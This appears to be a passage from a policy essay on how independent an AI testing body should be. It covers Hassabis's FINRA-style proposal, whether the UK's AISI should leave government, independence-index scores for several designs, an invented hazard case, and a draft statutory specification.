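In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is funded by the industry and oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities in areas including hacking, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of selling in the United States. The White House has considered a similar plan.

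A body funded by AI companies could match the salaries that developers pay, which few governments can do, and it would not have to ask a legislature for money every year. But companies would be paying their own examiners. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this with the credit-rating agencies, whose reputation suffered in the 2008 financial crisis because they took fees from the firms whose products they rated. The Council would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but not fund whoever defines "safe". An open letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) goes further and asks the Senate to have the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards.

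Gadinis thinks an industry body can become independent, and he gives accounting as an example. In 1973 the profession set up a committee in London to write international standards. The profession controlled the committee for decades, and American regulators refused to recognise its rules until it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it, whose members worked full time, left their firms and drew their salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

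This example is encouraging, but the committee took 28 years to become independent. It also changed because regulators had something it wanted, and companies follow its standards because the law requires them to. An AI standards board would need the same backing from governments, and in the United States that backing would again come from officials whom the president can dismiss, though an international board would at least not depend on one president.

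A weaker version began in September 2026, when the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that included outside safety audits. Hashim and colleagues report a deadline of 31 December for hiring the auditors. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will have the same conflict of interest as the credit-rating agencies, without FINRA's supervision.

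### Staying inside government or leaving

AISI would give up some advantages by leaving government. It can now reach the prime minister in a day, see intelligence about how criminals use AI, and ask ministers to raise any loss of access with Washington. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports another £120 million for AISI in the October 2026 Budget, and ministers might be less willing to fund an independent body that could embarrass them.

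Some of these advantages would remain if the body became independent. For example, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which licenses British reactors, is a separate statutory body, and its vetted staff handle secrets about nuclear security. Hiring might even become easier, because a body outside the civil service could set its own salaries if the Treasury agreed.

AISI would find the government's diplomatic help harder to replace. The worst known interference with its work came from Washington. There is no public evidence that a British minister has ever suppressed one of its findings, though outsiders would probably not know if one had. It is reasonable to doubt that AISI needs independence from British ministers now, but the government's conflict of interest will grow as it uses more AI and seeks more investment from developers.

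The best compromise is probably to move the testing out of the Cabinet Office and leave a small team there to negotiate access with other governments, receive the testers' findings and advise ministers on what to do. This would duplicate some work, and the present government dislikes duplication. AISI's staff would also have to move again soon after the July 2026 reorganisation. But the testers would no longer work for the people who decide how forcefully to respond to the hazards they find.

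### Scores on Gilardi's index

The estimates below apply Gilardi's index of formal independence to AISI and to two invented designs. One is the British statutory body specified at the end of this section. The other is a five-member American commission loosely based on Sunstein's sketch. The Senate would approve its members, who would serve seven-year terms and could not hold other jobs. Company fees would fund the commission.

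| Question | AISI now | British statutory body | American commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of term | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Who appoints | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Dismissal | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Other government offices | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reappointment | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Independence required | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| *Average for the head* | *0.06* | *0.87* | *0.43* |
| *Average for board members* | *0.00* | *0.87* | *0.43* |
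| Independence stated in law | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Duties to government | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Duties to parliament | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Who can overturn decisions | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| *Average for government and parliament* | *0.25* | *0.84* | *0.25* |
| Source of money | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Control of the budget | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Internal organisation | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
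| Staffing | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| *Average for finance and organisation* | *0.25* | *0.58* | *0.71* |
| Powers | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | **0.11** | **0.68** | **0.56** |

The first six answers apply to both the head and the board members, but AISI has no statutory board, so it scores zero for that part. A strict scorer would give AISI zero overall because it is part of a ministry. Oddly, nearly half of its 0.11 score comes from having no legal duty to report to Parliament.

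The commission's score is more misleading, because it is above Gilardi's average for separate regulators even though a president could dismiss every member the day after the commission opened. For-cause protection from dismissal would raise the score to only 0.61. The index adds its answers together, so a long term earns the same points whether or not the president can end it early.

The index also has no question about access to models. Removing the British body's legal power to demand models would lower its total by at most 0.05, although the body might then have nothing to test. AISI's score did not change when it lost access to American models for 17 days. The index does not measure the influence of staff who hope to work for a developer, or of foreign governments that can block a test. As with the Food Standards Agency, a right to publish adds nothing to the score.

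### An invented case

Suppose testers find that a fictional company's AI model, already on sale, will give working instructions for making a nerve agent if a user phrases the request in a certain way. Ministers are due to sign a £2 billion investment deal with the company a week later. In the American versions of this case, the commerce secretary is due to announce the deal.

| Structure | Who learns of it first | Who can delay it | Who can publish |
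|---|---|---|---|
| Protected unit in a department | The unit's directors, then the minister | The minister and senior officials | The directors, if their charter allows it and the minister does not withdraw it |
| British statutory body | Its board, then ministers | The board, and ministers who claim a security reason | The board |
| Commerce Department regulator | Government evaluators or private testers, then the commerce secretary | The commerce secretary and the White House | The department |
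| American commission | Five commissioners | The president, by threatening to dismiss them | The commission, or a member who dissents |
| Industry-funded body | Its staff, then the supervising agency | Company representatives on its board, and the supervising agency | The body, if its rules and the supervising agency allow it |

Under every structure, the developer would also learn of the problem almost immediately, because only the developer can fix it. An honest company might warn its customers itself, but a less honest one would have a week to argue that the test was unrealistic.

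With a protected unit, the minister could ask for a second round of tests taking ten days. Because this is a normal request, nobody would have to order a cover-up, and no outsider would know that it had delayed anything. But the minister could also get the intelligence agencies' opinion by Tuesday and postpone the signing.

The American commerce secretary could do the most good or the most harm. Under the SAFE AI Act, the evaluators might well have caught the fault before the model went on sale. If they had missed it, the secretary could use emergency powers to stop the model within hours, but would have to cancel a ceremony. Under the MONITOR or FRONTIER Act, a private organisation would also know about the finding, but would need to stay on good terms with the regulator.

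A president who dismissed commissioners that week would draw attention to the finding, so a quiet threat is more likely. In the industry-funded body, rival companies might want a competitor exposed, or might prefer a lenient precedent for when their own model fails.

The British statutory body looks best here, but its advantage depends on the rules for publishing its advice. A 28-day deadline would suit most subjects, but it would let a timid chair legally wait until three weeks after the signing. Publishing everything on Monday would be worse, because it would tell people how to get the instructions. The body needs a faster rule for serious hazards and a way to disclose that a hazard exists without revealing how to exploit it.

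### A draft specification

The specification below is for a British body that tests models and leaves decisions about their release to ministers. Its numbers are suggestions.

- **Legal duty.** The body must assess serious risks to the public from frontier AI and report what it finds. The Act names the risks, including weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of human control, and ministers can remove one only with a vote in Parliament. The body has no duty to promote AI, its use in government or the British testing industry. Ministers may ask it questions but may not instruct it on its methods or findings.

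- **Appointments.** The board has seven members, including the chair, and each serves a single seven-year term. One term ends each year, so a new government would wait three to four years to appoint a majority. The first members would need terms of one to seven years to start the rotation. Ministers choose from candidates whom an independent panel approves, and a committee of MPs must consent. Ministers can dismiss a member only for misconduct, incapacity or failure to do the job, and must publish the reasons. Members hold no other government post, and no more than two may have worked for a developer in the previous five years.

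- **Funding.** The Treasury fixes the budget for five years, adjusts it for inflation and adds money when Parliament adds duties. The body publishes the amount it asked for. AISI's annual budget of about £66 million is a reasonable start, though the Ada Lovelace Institute says that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year. Taxes should pay at first, because a levy would fall mainly on a few American companies.

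- **Access to models.** Anyone who offers a frontier model in the UK must give the body access at least 30 days before release, and again before major changes. This includes a version with reduced safeguards and information about training. If the body has not finished in time, the developer may go ahead, but the body says publicly that its tests were incomplete. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, including those that begin in a test. Those that break these rules face fines based on worldwide turnover, as in the EU. A company that withholds a model at a foreign government's request must tell the body within two days, and the body publishes that fact.

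Under this law, a developer could still delay launching in Britain or not launch there at all, though it would lose a market of nearly 70 million people. The law also could not apply to models that an American company used only in its own offices, so Britain would still need agreements with the United States to cover those.

- **Publication.** The body publishes ordinary advice within 28 days. When a second team has confirmed a serious hazard, the body has one day to tell the developer, the minister and the chair of the supervising committee, all at the same time. Within three more days it publishes a notice that names the model and the type of hazard but not the method. A fuller report follows once the developer has fixed the fault, or after 90 days. In the invented case, even if confirmation took until Wednesday, the notice would appear by Sunday, the day before the signing.

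- **Security exception.** A minister can hold back a notice or a passage only if publishing it would help someone cause serious harm. A senior judge must agree, and the order lapses after 14 days unless the judge renews it. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which already sees secret material, receives the full text immediately. Embarrassment, trade talks and a company's share price are not valid reasons. Telling the body a secret about a hazard does not stop it from publishing what its own tests found, because otherwise a minister could silence it with a briefing.

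- **Staff moving to and from developers.** Recruits sell any shares in developers and do not test a former employer's models for a year. Senior staff may not lobby the government for a developer for two years after leaving. Technical staff who join a developer first take three months' paid leave, without access to new results. If they stay for two years on average and all of them leave for developers, this adds an eighth to the technical pay bill. Six months would be safer, but it would add a quarter and might put off good candidates.

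- **Review by Parliament.** The Act names one committee to supervise the body, so that a reorganisation of departments cannot leave the question open. The body's leaders appear before it twice a year and answer its requests for a meeting within ten working days. The National Audit Office reports every year on whether the body has stayed independent of developers, as the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors do for private testers. Parliament reviews the whole Act after three years, because the models, and possibly the countries that make them, will have changed by then.
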